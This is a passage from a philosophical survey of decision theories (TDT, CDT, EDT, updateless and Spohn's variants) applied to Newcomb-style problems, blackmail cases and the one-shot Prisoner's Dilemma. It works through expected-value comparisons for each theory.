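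Others were less sure what TDT implied. One early reader had assumed that it already covered the mugging, and a LessWrong post from November 2010 was titled "Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?" Both answers are possible if the theory does not say how much an agent should condition on. But Yudkowsky's own statements in 2009 are evidence against the view that his original theory included a general rule that the agent should pay.

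Updateless EDT recommends paying, and so does updateless CDT if the policy was in place before the prediction. The mugging is the first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where Dai presents an algorithm that does no explicit updating. The recommendation still depends on the agent's prior, and the same formula would favor refusing if she had started out more than about 99.01% confident of heads.

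### What an early decision would imply on Spohn's theory

Spohn's 2012 paper does not discuss any of these cases, so his verdicts have to come from applying his graphs to them. The hitchhiker is the easiest, because the driver reads her decision much as the scanner reads an intention in the toxin puzzle:

```
decision --> driver's judgement --> rescue
decision --> payment in town
```

If she makes her decision in the desert, deciding to pay is worth $989,901 and deciding not to pay is worth $10,000. She should decide to pay, and then pay when she gets to town. But if the driver judged her before she had decided, and by luck she is in town anyway, her decision can affect only the payment, so she should keep the $100.

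The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. A decision the agent makes before the prediction causes both the prediction and her response to the request. Deciding to pay has an expected value of $4,950, so she should decide to pay and keep to that decision if the coin lands heads. An agent who first decides after the coin lands heads should refuse. But the predictor may give no warning, so an early decision would usually have to be a standing commitment that the agent has never thought about. Spohn regarded such commitments as the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem.

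The transparent boxes raise a further difficulty. An early decision to take only box B, whatever she sees, is worth $990,000, and an early decision to take both is worth $11,000, so she should decide to take one box. The best policy is worth $10 more than that, but it makes her act depend on whether the box is full. In Spohn's reflexive graphs, an act's only parent is a decision node, so what she sees can influence her act only by influencing a decision she makes after looking.

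Spohn's unfinished rule for agents who make several decisions applies here. An agent who decides again in front of a full box takes both boxes. A sophisticated chooser, who works backwards from her last decision, can foresee this. A competent predictor would foresee it too, so the sophisticated chooser can expect only $11,000. A resolute agent, who keeps to her original plan, can expect $990,010.

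Spohn's procedure allows an agent either to settle a whole course of action at once or to wait and see, and he says that each is sometimes the wiser choice. His theory's advice in the transparent problem depends on which she should do there, but he gives no general rule for choosing.

These are the resulting recommendations for an agent who has seen a full box, reached town or been asked for $100. Those for Spohn's theory are derived as above.

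| Theory | Full box B | In town | After heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT, observation held fixed | Take both | Refuse | Refuse |
| TDT, recalculating what depends on the output | Leave $1,000 | Pay | Refuse |
| TDT, observation left out | Leave $1,000 | Pay | Pay |
| Spohn, decision made before the prediction | Leave $1,000 | Pay | Pay |
| Spohn, decision made after the observation | Take both | Refuse | Refuse |
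| Updateless CDT, policy in place before the prediction | Leave $1,000 | Pay | Pay |
| Updateless CDT, policy adopted after the prediction | Take both | Refuse | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | Leave $1,000 | Pay | Pay |

### Binding oneself in advance

One argument for keeping to the best policy is that the agent would have bound herself to it if she could. Before the prediction, a CDT agent would pay up to $979,010 for a device that forced her to follow the best policy with the transparent boxes, and up to $4,950 for one that forced her to pay in the mugging. An agent who follows the best policy without such a device gets the same benefit and doesn't have to pay for one.

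A wish to bind oneself can be a sign of irrationality. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an old finding about gambles. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of gambles is the same as the first, except that the player has only a 34% chance of getting to play. Someone with both preferences would pay a penny to switch gambles before learning whether she gets to play, and another penny to switch back afterwards. This would leave her with her original gamble and two pennies poorer, so she would do better to commit to one choice at the start.

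A causal decision theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem involves no such change of preference. The agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 throughout. She wants to bind herself early because doing so will influence the predictor, and a later choice won't.

Yudkowsky compares this with a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen, in which one player, Row, moves first and can either trust the other player, Column, or play safe. If Row trusts Column, Column can cooperate, which gives Row 4 and Column 3, or exploit Row, which gives Row 1 and Column 4. If Row plays safe, Column's best reply leaves them with 2 each. Row expects Column to exploit any trust, so Row plays safe. Column would accept 2.8 instead of 3 in return for being unable to exploit Row, as long as Row knew about it. Column would make this commitment to change what Row does, not to guard against a change of mind.

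Yudkowsky answers that committing early in Newcomb's problem gains nothing over choosing late. The predictor is equally accurate either way, so one-boxers get the same money whether they resolved in advance or chose on the spot. He considers an agent inconsistent over time if she would pay to decide early when the timing doesn't affect what people get. The causal decision theorist will object that someone who resolves early causes the million to be in the box, while someone who one-boxes late only receives it. Yudkowsky admits that his argument "only thinly conceals" this disagreement.

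The gym membership example shows that the argument from binding is too broad as it stands. Joining gains the agent $50 if she preregistered last year and so gets the discount, and loses her $50 if she didn't. A year ago, she would have been happy to bind herself to preregistering and then joining. Suppose she now thinks there is only a 30% chance that she preregistered. The expected value of joining is 0.3 × $50 − 0.7 × $50 = −$20, so she should not join, even though she would have bound herself to a plan that included joining.

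Someone who pays in the mugging can consistently stay out of the gym, because the gym discount depended on whether she preregistered, not on a prediction about whether she would join. The $10,000 on tails does depend on how she would respond to heads. Her reason for paying is then that a benefit depended on the response she is now choosing, rather than that she would have bound herself to pay. A causal decision theorist thinks this dependence is irrelevant once the benefit has been settled.

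### Rewriting one's own program

Another argument concerns an agent that can change how it decides. Suppose a CDT program expects to face Newcomb's problem and can rewrite itself before the prediction. If it stays as it is, it will find box B empty and get $1,000. If it adds an exception to take only box B in Newcomb's problem, it will get $1,000,000. By its own causal standard, it should make the change. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes the rewritten program as "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT".

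Yudkowsky calls a decision method *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent who uses it would wish to use a different one. He does not think this always shows a fault in the method. In one example, a superintelligence offers a parent two boxes and threatens to kill her daughter unless she picks the one that comes first alphabetically *for that reason*. It can read her thoughts, so picking that box to save her daughter would not be enough. If she can rewrite her own mind, she should make herself choose alphabetically this once, but alphabetical order is still a bad way to make decisions. Using reflective inconsistency as an objection therefore requires some account of which problems are fair tests.

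It also gives a CDT agent no reason to change once the prediction has been made. Yudkowsky imagines that a black hole is approaching Earth. Box A holds a device with a 5% chance of deflecting it, and box B holds either nothing or a device with a 99% chance. A causal decision theorist who first considers the problem after the predictor has left will take both boxes. He agrees that it would have been better to change his way of deciding beforehand, or even to be someone who changes at the last moment, but he thinks it is too late to become such a person. Yudkowsky regards this as a blind spot that survives reflection. The causal decision theorist can answer that his judgement is the same at every level because it is correct.

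The test also raises a problem for TDT. Before the coin toss, a TDT agent who would condition on heads has reason to rewrite herself so that she will pay, which makes her reflectively inconsistent by Yudkowsky's own standard. Updateless agents do better here, provided their policy is already in place and their prior matches what they believe before the toss.

In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai proposed a game in which even a TDT agent would rather have a CDT program play for her. If both players cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. The opponents are TDT programs that assign equal probability to facing a TDT program or a CDT program. They cooperate because other TDT programs will make the same choice, so cooperating yields 2.5 on average and defecting yields only 1. A designer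 who enters a CDT program against them therefore gets 6, instead of the 5 she would get by entering a TDT program.

Yudkowsky found the example interesting but thought it fell outside the class of problems his claim covered. In his view, the TDT programs respond to how the other player's decision depends on theirs, whereas his theory was meant for cases where others respond only to what the agent decides.

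### Whether the richer agents are the rational ones

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Gibbard and Harper concluded from this that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will be richly rewarded.

The philosopher James Joyce developed the reply in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage Yudkowsky quotes. Rachel takes the thousand dollars and Irene refuses it. Rachel admits she would have been better off as the refusing type, but still thinks taking the money was right. The million was never available to her, so the thousand was the most she could get. When she wishes she were like Irene, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

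Spohn gave up this kind of reply because he came to think that it must be a poor sort of rationality that leaves people complaining when irrationality is rewarded. By itself, this expresses dissatisfaction more than it refutes Joyce. Spohn's positive argument is that Rachel's options depended partly on what she had already decided. If a rational person is already committed to refusing the thousand before the prediction is made, then Irene has her options because she is rational, and the psychologist who pays her is not rewarding a mistake. The argument works only if such a commitment counts as a decision.

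Yudkowsky concedes that an agent's wealth does not by itself show that she decided well. In the chewing-gum case, people who abstain live longer because fewer of them have the harmful gene, but this doesn't make abstaining wise. A predictor might also empty box B for everyone who accepts a certain decision theory, whatever they would choose. He therefore restricts the argument to *decision-determined* problems, in which the agent's payoff depends on nothing about her except what she decides. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor is equally reliable about everyone. A person who takes one box out of superstition then gets the same million as one who has reasoned carefully.

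It is hard to accuse the driver in the hitchhiker case of setting out to reward irrationality. He wants $100 for a trip that costs him $20, and he does not care about anyone's theory of rationality. Yudkowsky compares him to someone choosing between two kinds of heavy box, one that yields $100 when he leaves the desert and one that yields nothing. Joyce's defence still applies, since a selfish hitchhiker can say that the rescue was never available to her.

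A causal decision theorist may prefer a narrower class of fair problems. In *action-determined* problems, the payoffs depend only on acts the agent has actually performed, and Yudkowsky agrees that no agent systematically does better on these than a CDT agent. He acknowledges that he has not shown CDT to be irrational, but claims that it is reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes some from real life.

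His definition of a decision-determined problem also requires that the payoffs depend only on decisions that the agent *definitely faces* at some point. The ordinary Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because she always faces the choice between one box and two. Read strictly, though, the definition excludes three cases in this section. In the mugging, nobody asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails, but whether she gets the $10,000 depends on how she would have answered. A hitchhiker whom the driver leaves in the desert never faces the choice of whether to pay, and an agent who finds box B empty never faces the choice with a full one.

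One could widen the class to include decisions the agent would have faced if things had gone differently. An agent who follows the policy with the best average result would then do best on average. But this follows from how she chooses her policy, so it is not independent evidence that she is rational.

The comparison of wealth also depends on whom it includes. In Gibbard and Harper's experiment, the richest subjects were the 100 who found the million and then took the thousand. Likewise, among people whose coin landed heads, those who refuse are $100 richer than those who pay. People who pay are richer only if the comparison includes those whose coin landed tails. An agent who accepts the argument from wealth must therefore give weight to circumstances she knows are not her own.

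Many philosophers find this unacceptable. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to leave the thousand when one already has the million, and concluded that the argument from wealth must also be wrong in the original problem. *On Functional Decision Theory* calls FDT's recommendation in the transparent case "insane".

Yudkowsky replies that if people judged every new theory by whether its advice seemed absurd under their present one, they could never change theories. He imagines Abby, whose mind has a fault that makes her choose alphabetically whenever she has exactly four options. She picks an "eight percent chance of winning $100" over a "ninety percent chance of winning $10,000", and any other choice seems absurd to her. She can still discover the fault by comparing the gambles' expected values, $8 and $9,000. This example supports Yudkowsky less than he needs, because Abby's calculation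 uses everything she knows about her situation and still shows that she is choosing the worse gamble. If an agent who sees that box B is full does the same, she finds that taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more.

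## Genes, duplicates and blackmail: which correlations count

An agent's choice may be correlated with a prediction about it, with one of her genes, or with the choice of a stranger who happens to reason exactly as she does. Any theory that is not limited to the effects of the act needs a rule for which of these she should treat as depending on her choice. Correlation, causation and shared computation usually occur together, so the theories give different answers only in cases where some occur without the others.

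### Chewing gum

In the chewing-gum case, chewing lowers an agent's risk of death from 55% to 48.5% if her chance of having the gene stays at 50%. Chewers still die far more often than abstainers, because 95% of them carry the gene. The causal theories all recommend chewing, wherever they locate the choice:

```
gene --> decision or policy --> chewing --> abscess
gene --> abscess
```

On Spohn's theory, the gene is an earlier cause of the decision, like the unknown factor in Eells's graph, so the reduction leaves no link between the gene and the act. An agent who follows updateless CDT intervenes on her policy, which directly cuts the arrow from the gene. The date of the policy matters greatly in Newcomb's problem but not here, because no policy changes anyone's genes.

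Barnett discusses a similar case in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and notices a difficulty for his own policy-based theory. He identifies a person's policy with the neurons that carry out her decision procedure. If the lesion affects what she decides, one could count it as part of her policy. Choosing a policy would then include choosing whether to have the lesion, and she should not smoke. Barnett thinks the lesion merely influences the policy, but he admits that the line between influencing a policy and being part of it looks "worryingly arbitrary".

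A TDT agent chews gum if no arrow leads from the gene to the output of her computation. This is easy to accept when the gene only makes people want gum. Yudkowsky considers a harder version in which the gene affects how people reason. He points out that if everyone were a causal decision theorist, everyone who had read the studies would chew, so among these readers chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. To keep the correlation, he supposes that people without the gene follow an instinctive form of EDT and avoid gum, while the gene gives its carriers a different way of deciding that leads them to chew.

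In Yudkowsky's diagram, the gene determines which of two computations a person runs, but it does not affect what either one outputs. Louie, a carrier, can suppose that the carriers' computation outputs "don't chew". Every carrier then abstains, abstaining is no longer a sign of good genes, and 99% of carriers die instead of 89%. To conclude that he would probably lack the gene if he abstained, Louie would have to imagine that his computation gives one answer in his own case and another in every other carrier's.

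Yudkowsky also suggests a test in which abscesses are painful but not fatal, and each day brings a separate chance of getting one. An EDT agent without the gene could try chewing gum for a few months. She would expect the high rate of abscesses found among chewers but observe the low rate of a non-carrier who chews. The result counts against an EDT agent who ignores what she knows about herself. It doesn't favour TDT over CDT, since a causal decision theorist also expects gum to help her, whatever her genes.

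### What an inclination reveals

Altair works out how strong a correlation must be to put an EDT agent off a harmless pleasure. His example is the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which many people carry and which makes infected rats less afraid of cats. Suppose that it also makes people fond of cats and sometimes makes them ill. Let s be the small benefit of adoring cats and B the large cost of the illness. An EDT agent adores cats only if

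s / B > P(ill | adores cats) − P(ill | does not)

If the illness is 1,000 times as bad as the affection is good, she will avoid cats whenever the difference is more than a tenth of a percentage point. Altair objects that her choice should not depend on this difference at all, because adoring cats does not infect anyone.

According to the tickle defence of EDT, an agent who knows her own inclinations already has this evidence. To see what the defence achieves in the gum case, suppose that the gene works through a craving, which 95% of carriers and 5% of other people have. Suppose also that people have so far chewed gum exactly when they craved it. This produces the original correlation between chewing and the gene. If the act adds no evidence once the agent knows about her craving, her risks are as follows:

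| What she knows about her craving | Risk if she chews | Risk if she abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.95% | 15.4% |
| She has it | 84.95% | 94.6% |
| She doesn't have it | 12.05% | 15.4% |

An EDT agent who knows nothing about her craving abstains. One who knows whether she has it chews in either case.

An updateless EDT agent cannot use this defence directly, since she does not condition on her craving. But she can choose a policy that responds to it. If her choice of policy is no evidence about the gene, each policy has this risk by her prior probabilities:

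| Policy | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| Always chew | 48.5% |
| Chew only with the craving | 50.2% |
| Chew only without the craving | 53.3% |
| Never chew | 55% |

She always chews. The result changes if the gene influences which policy people adopt. Suppose that 95% of those who adopt "always chew" are carriers, compared with 5% of those who adopt "never chew". Always chewing then has a risk of 84.95% and never chewing a risk of 15.4%, so she abstains. Noticing that she leans towards chewing does not help her, because the probabilities she uses to evaluate policies leave out what she has noticed.

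Barnett therefore prefers a causal theory of policies to an evidential one. He argues that the lesion correlates with policies as well as acts, so an agent who conditions on her policy will not smoke. His conclusion follows if the lesion affects people's policies, as the gene does in Louie's world. If the lesion affects only the cravings that a policy responds to, updateless EDT agrees with the causal theories.

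### Three ways of predicting a choice

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a smoking case with the same stakes as Newcomb's problem. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. A lesion that makes people love smoking causes cancer in 99% of its carriers, while only 1% of people without the lesion get cancer. They would have the agent smoke in this case but take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides and the lesion has no model at all.

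The right choice in Newcomb's problem then depends on how the predictor works, which many versions leave open. In one version that Barnett quotes, the psychologist may have relied on a gene that determines the agent's choice, a study of the agent's childhood, or her responses to inkblots. The following three predictors separate these possibilities.

Suppose that a *modeller* works out where the agent's reasoning will lead before she has thought about the boxes, and is right 99% of the time. A TDT agent draws an arrow from her computation to the prediction and takes one box, because its expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for both. Updateless CDT gives the same figures if the program that the modeller studied counts as her policy. EDT and updateless EDT also recommend one box. An EDT agent may know all her desires and still not know what she will conclude, so her act gives her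 evidence about the prediction. Spohn's theory recommends both boxes, because the agent had not yet decided when the modeller studied her. Spohn could avoid recommending both only by counting her existing disposition as a decision.

An *observer*, by contrast, ignores the agent's reasoning and looks for a commitment she has already made. Spohn's graph fits this case, so an agent who has made the commitment should keep it and take one box. Updateless CDT gives the same advice if the commitment is her policy or an effect of it. An EDT agent who can't remember whether she made a commitment takes one box, because doing so is evidence that she did. If she does remember, her act is no further evidence about the box, and she takes both. An updateless EDT agent does not condition on the memory, so she takes one box.

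In TDT, the agent's choice depends on where her commitment came from. If she made it earlier through the same reasoning she is using now, it depends on the output of her computation, and she takes one box. But suppose she swore as a child to take one box because her grandmother asked her to, and now cares only about money. The oath is part of her starting state. Supposing a different output does not change the oath, so she takes both boxes. On Spohn's theory, she should take one box, as long as the oath left her with a settled intention.

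Lastly, a *geneticist* reads a gene that half the population has. Of its carriers, 70% take one box, compared with 30% of other people. She fills box B for carriers only, so her predictions are right 70% of the time. Conditioning on the act gives these values:

V(one box) = 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $700,000

V(two boxes) = 0.3 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $301,000

Intervening on the act, the decision, the policy or the computation leaves the chance of a full box at 50%. Taking one box then has an expected value of $500,000 and taking both has an expected value of $501,000, so CDT, TDT, Spohn's theory and updateless CDT all recommend taking both. As in the gum case, which has the same structure but with health at stake instead of money, an EDT agent who knows her inclination also takes both, and so does an updateless EDT agent if policies carry no evidence about the gene.

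| Theory | Modeller | Observer | Geneticist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both | Both | Both |
| EDT | One | One, unless she knows whether she was committed | One, unless she knows her inclination |
| TDT | One | One, if the same reasoning produced the commitment | Both |
| Spohn | Both, unless her disposition counts as a decision | One, if she had committed herself | Both |
| Updateless CDT, policy in place before the prediction | One | One | Both |
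| Updateless CDT, policy adopted after the prediction | Both | Both | Both |
| Updateless EDT | One | One | One, if policies are evidence about the gene |

The last column is awkward for Barnett, who recommends one box in the version he quotes. If the psychologist in that version relied on a gene, the agent's policy did not influence the prediction, even if the gene fully determined the policy. The agent should then take both boxes, by Barnett's own reasoning about the lesion. She may not know which method the psychologist used. In that case, with these prizes, a TDT agent should take one box if the chance that the psychologist modelled her is above about 1 in 980.

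### A duplicate with no shared history

A predictor normally gets her information about an agent from that agent, directly or indirectly. Altair gives a version of the calculator example without this connection. Maya engineers build a multiplying device from cords and pegs, and mapmakers in Song-dynasty China automate the abacus. Both groups enter 758,439 and 990,452. No information has passed between the two civilizations for thousands of years, but if both devices work, they will give the same product. Altair adds that the builders could also be two alien species.

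The same can happen with decisions. Suppose that a being on a distant planet happens to run the same program as Andy, and that both hear the same description of Newcomb's problem. A machine built before anyone had heard of Andy puts the million in his box B if and only if the distant being takes one box. Suppose also that nobody picked the being because its program matched Andy's, since searching for a match would make his program a cause of what ends up in the box. Andy knows about the match but has not yet worked out what he will do.

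A TDT agent in Andy's position draws one computation node with arrows to his own choice and the being's. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, as when the experimenters copied him. EDT and updateless EDT also recommend one box, because his choice or policy is evidence of what the being does. CDT, Spohn's theory and updateless CDT recommend both boxes, because neither Andy's decision nor his program influences the being. Spohn's argument for one-boxing started from the principle that correlated events are causally connected. Andy and the being have no causal connection, and Spohn could say that their match is a coincidence on which a rational agent should not rely.

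Barnett's policy-based theory also recommends taking both boxes. Andy and the distant being are like the machines that the two graduate students happened to build alike, without a shared algorithm on the whiteboard. If Andy had run a different program, the being would still have run the original one. Barnett concludes that calling someone a "logical copy" leaves out how the two came to be alike, which the agent needs to know.

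A defender of TDT can accept that last claim and reply that Andy is asking what this program should output, knowing that the being runs it too, rather than what would have happened if he had run another one. On Barnett's theory, two agents who are equally certain that their duplicates will choose as they do can receive opposite advice because of what someone once wrote on a whiteboard. Barnett also relies on David Lewis's argument that a prediction needs only some "potentially predictive process", such as a replica of the agent facing the same problem. The distant being would meet that loose standard as well as any replica, so Barnett has to add that a replica must share a source with the agent.

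In the physical graph of MacDermott and colleagues, two agents with the same code still have separate policies, so even a shared source is not enough for their correlation to count. Barnett avoids this by treating the shared code as the policy.

### Blackmail based on the original program

The location of the policy also matters in two blackmail problems from Soares and Fallenstein. In the simpler one, a researcher who can predict what an artificial agent will do from its program considers releasing a virus. The virus will cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher doesn't want to lose money, so he releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay.

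Once the researcher has released the virus, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 is better than losing $150. The researcher foresees this and blackmails the agent. An updateless CDT agent whose policy is in place before the researcher studies it refuses, because he never releases the virus if the policy is to refuse.

In *retro blackmail*, the researcher works from the agent's *original* source code. After he obtains it, but before he decides whether to deploy the virus, the agent can modify itself so that it will always refuse to pay. He takes this opportunity into account. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should modify itself, because the researcher could then infer from the original code that it would do so, and he would not deploy the virus.

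A CDT agent reasons differently. Let p be its probability that the researcher will release the virus, which it regards as independent of what it does now:

U(modify) = −$150 × p

U(do not modify) = −$100 × p

It prefers not to modify itself unless p is zero. An agent that was sure the virus was coming would pay almost $50 to avoid the modification.

Soares and Fallenstein claim that updateless CDT fails here too. The researcher predicts the agent by reasoning about another instance started from the original code. If that instance decides to modify itself, there will be no blackmail, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself too. If it decides not to, the virus will come anyway and the modification only makes things worse. No policy the agent adopts after its creation influences what the other instance does, so an agent that chooses the causally best policy is still open to blackmail.

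Barnett agrees about CDT but not about policy-based causal theories. He uses the same graph as for Newcomb's problem, with the researcher's copy in place of the prediction and the virus in place of box B. His policy node is the original code, so the copy is one of its effects. The agent modifies itself because a policy of paying leads to blackmail and a loss of $100, while a policy of modifying itself and refusing costs nothing.

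Each side is right about its own version of the theory. Soares and Fallenstein assume that an agent can choose only what its program does after its creation, while Barnett lets it choose the program itself. But the problem returns in Barnett's version if the forecast is made before the code exists. Suppose the researcher never saw the code but knew the programmer well, and predicted what kind of agent she would build before she had written anything. Barnett says that an agent has no control over the person who wrote its code, so its policy has no influence on this forecast. The agent therefore faces the same choice as a CDT agent, between −$150 × p and −$100 × p, and does not modify itself.

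A TDT agent modifies itself in both versions, provided the researcher's forecast depends on the outcome of its reasoning. It compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and it chooses before any virus appears, so the question of how to treat an observation does not arise. An EDT agent also modifies itself at this stage, because doing so is evidence that the researcher foresaw a refusal. On Spohn's theory, the agent decides too late to affect either forecast, unless its original program already counts as a decision.

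### A letter about termites

Another blackmail case separates EDT from updateless EDT. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A psychologist who is always honest and never wrong finds out whether it is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

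- The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. The problem is called *XOR blackmail*, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is. Barnett gives no probability for the termites, so suppose that it is 1%. Her two policies then have these results:

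| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter arrives, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter arrives, loses $1,000,000 | −$10,000 |

Refusing is better by $990, since paying does nothing about the termites. But once the letter arrives, an EDT agent reasons that if she pays, the house must be sound and she loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, it must have termites and she loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, and because the psychologist knows that she would, she receives a letter whenever her house is sound.

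Soares and Fallenstein had described the problem earlier, with larger demands. An artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher sends it a letter demanding $100 million. The policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for refusing.

Knowing her own inclinations does not help the EDT agent in this case. The termites do not affect what she wants, so her desires cannot reveal them. The correlation comes from the letter, which depends on both the termites and her response. She still pays if the psychologist predicts her response correctly only 99% of the time. The chance of termites after the letter is then about 0.01% if she pays and 50% if she refuses, so she expects to lose about $1,102 by paying and $500,000 by refusing.

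An updateless EDT agent refuses to pay because she evaluates her policy as if she had not seen the letter. Without the letter, her policy is no evidence about termites, so their probability is 1% whether she would pay or refuse. The letter is a common effect of the termites and the prediction, so learning of it makes the two correlated, just as rain and a sprinkler become correlated once you see that the sidewalk is wet. The agent avoids the only correlation that gave her a reason to pay by not conditioning on the letter. In the gum case, the correlation was there from the start, so not updating can't remove it.

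The causal theories also recommend refusing. A CDT agent may change her probability of termites when she reads the letter, but that new probability is the same whether she pays or refuses, and paying costs her another $1,000. An agent who follows Spohn's theory can reason the same way if she decides after reading the letter. If she decides beforehand, her decision affects only the letter and the payment, so refusing is better by $990. Refusing is better by the same $990 under updateless CDT.

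TDT's advice depends on whether the agent updates on the letter before or after setting her output. If she updates first, the probability of termites is the same for both outputs, and she refuses. She also refuses if she leaves the letter out of the calculation. But if she sets her output first and then conditions on having received the letter, she gets the same figures as an EDT agent and pays. This is because, if the output is "pay", she could have received the letter only if the house is sound, and if it is "refuse", only if the house has termites. TDT's formula has this order if one reads it literally and includes the letter in what the agent knows about her starting state. A CDT agent avoids the problem because her act does not influence whether the letter was sent, whereas the output of a TDT agent's computation does.

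Barnett considers how a defender of EDT might respond. The termites and the psychologist's prediction both lie in the past, and the letter links each to what the agent does, so a one-boxer who treats the prediction as depending on her choice might be expected to treat the termites the same way. Barnett answers that being the kind of agent who pays influences the prediction, but not whether the house has termites. The defender of EDT can still point out that, among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. But this comparison leaves out everyone who did not receive a letter. Among all the people whose houses the psychologist investigates, those who would pay and those who would refuse are equally likely to have termites, and those who would refuse are $990 better off on average.

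## Cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents choose, and each has to judge what the other will do. In the usual story, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. A suspect who stays silent cooperates with the other, and one who informs defects. The numbers below are utilities, with Ann's first:

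| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two play only once, cannot communicate, and care only about their own payoffs.

### Why CDT defects against a copy

Let p be Ann's credence that Bob cooperates. Her act has no influence on his, so p is the same in both lines:

U(cooperate) = 3p

U(defect) = 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is. Suppose that Bob is an exact copy of Ann, and that she is certain they will choose alike. If she expects to cooperate, then p is 1, and she would get 5 by defecting but only 3 by cooperating, so she has reason to change her mind. If she expects to defect, then p is 0, and she would get 1 by defecting but 0 by cooperating, so she has no reason to change her mind. Two copies who follow CDT therefore get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.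 A causal decision theorist will answer that Bob was going to defect anyway, so Ann would have got nothing by cooperating.

### Superrationality and the 5/7 threshold

In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described another way of reasoning, which he called "superrationality". If all the players are rational and know this about each other, they will reach the same answer, so each should give the answer that is best when everyone gives it. Here, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so by this reasoning both should cooperate. If Ann decides to defect because she is confident that Bob will cooperate, and Bob reasons as she does, he will defect too and each will get 1.

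Some philosophers argue similarly from a "mirror principle", the principle that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, accepts the conclusion but finds the argument insufficient. Mutual defection also satisfies the principle, and the argument doesn't explain why a rational agent may choose between the two matching outcomes as though both were open to her. He also finds the argument hard to apply when the players' situations differ.

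Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of superrationality that allows mutual cooperation "under certain circumstances". It supplies the missing step with a computation node:

```
output of the shared computation --> Ann's act
output of the shared computation --> Bob's act
```

If Ann sets the output to "cooperate", both players cooperate and she gets 3. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets 1. She works out what follows from each output and compares the results, without assuming beforehand that rational players cooperate.

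Suppose now that Bob's choice matches her output with probability x, whichever output she gives:

T(cooperate) = 3x

T(defect) = x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − 4x

Cooperating is better when 7x is greater than 5, which means x must be above 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, cooperating has an expected value of 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At 60%, the values are 1.8 and 2.6. In Newcomb's problem an accuracy just above 50% was enough, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. Here the gain from exploiting a cooperator is large compared with the gain from cooperating together. The forum post *A Case for Cooperation* uses prison sentences of one year each if both prisoners stay silent and two years each if both inform. If only one informs, that prisoner goes free and the other serves three years. With those figures the threshold is 3/4.

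Bob may be more likely to match one output than the other. Altair therefore keeps separate probabilities in his analysis of the game. Let c be the chance that Bob cooperates if Ann's output is "cooperate", and d the chance that he cooperates if it is "defect". Cooperating is then worth 3c and defecting 1 + 4d:

| Opponent | c | d | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
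| Foresees Ann's choice with 90% accuracy and returns it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Foresees Ann's choice and defects regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated reasoner who cooperates half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

A TDT agent cooperates only with the first two. Bob's ability to predict her gives her no reason to cooperate unless he also responds to the prediction.

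An opponent who merely resembles Ann falls somewhere in between. Suppose that with probability g he runs the same computation, and that otherwise he cooperates with probability b whatever she decides. Then c is g + (1 − g)b and d is (1 − g)b, and cooperating is better when

g > (1 + b) / (3 + b)

The threshold is 1/3 if unrelated opponents always defect, 3/7 if they cooperate half the time, and 1/2 if they always cooperate. Ann needs a greater chance of a shared computation when unrelated opponents are more likely to cooperate, because she gains more by defecting against them.

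The main difficulty for this route is that Ann seldom knows g or x. Altair admits that the standard story includes almost no information about the opponent, but he thinks it is often reasonable to assume that a cooperator has a better than even chance of meeting another cooperator. With the payoffs in this table, that may not be enough, since at a 51% chance of a match, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.53 and defecting 2.96. Cooperation can also fail because the players' estimates differ. If Ann thinks the chance of a match is 80% and Bob, who uses the same rule, thinks it is 60%, she cooperates, he defects, and she gets nothing. A defender of TDT can correctly reply that Ann's estimate was too high because she should have considered how Bob would estimate their similarity, but she then needs a theory of how similar agents judge similarity.

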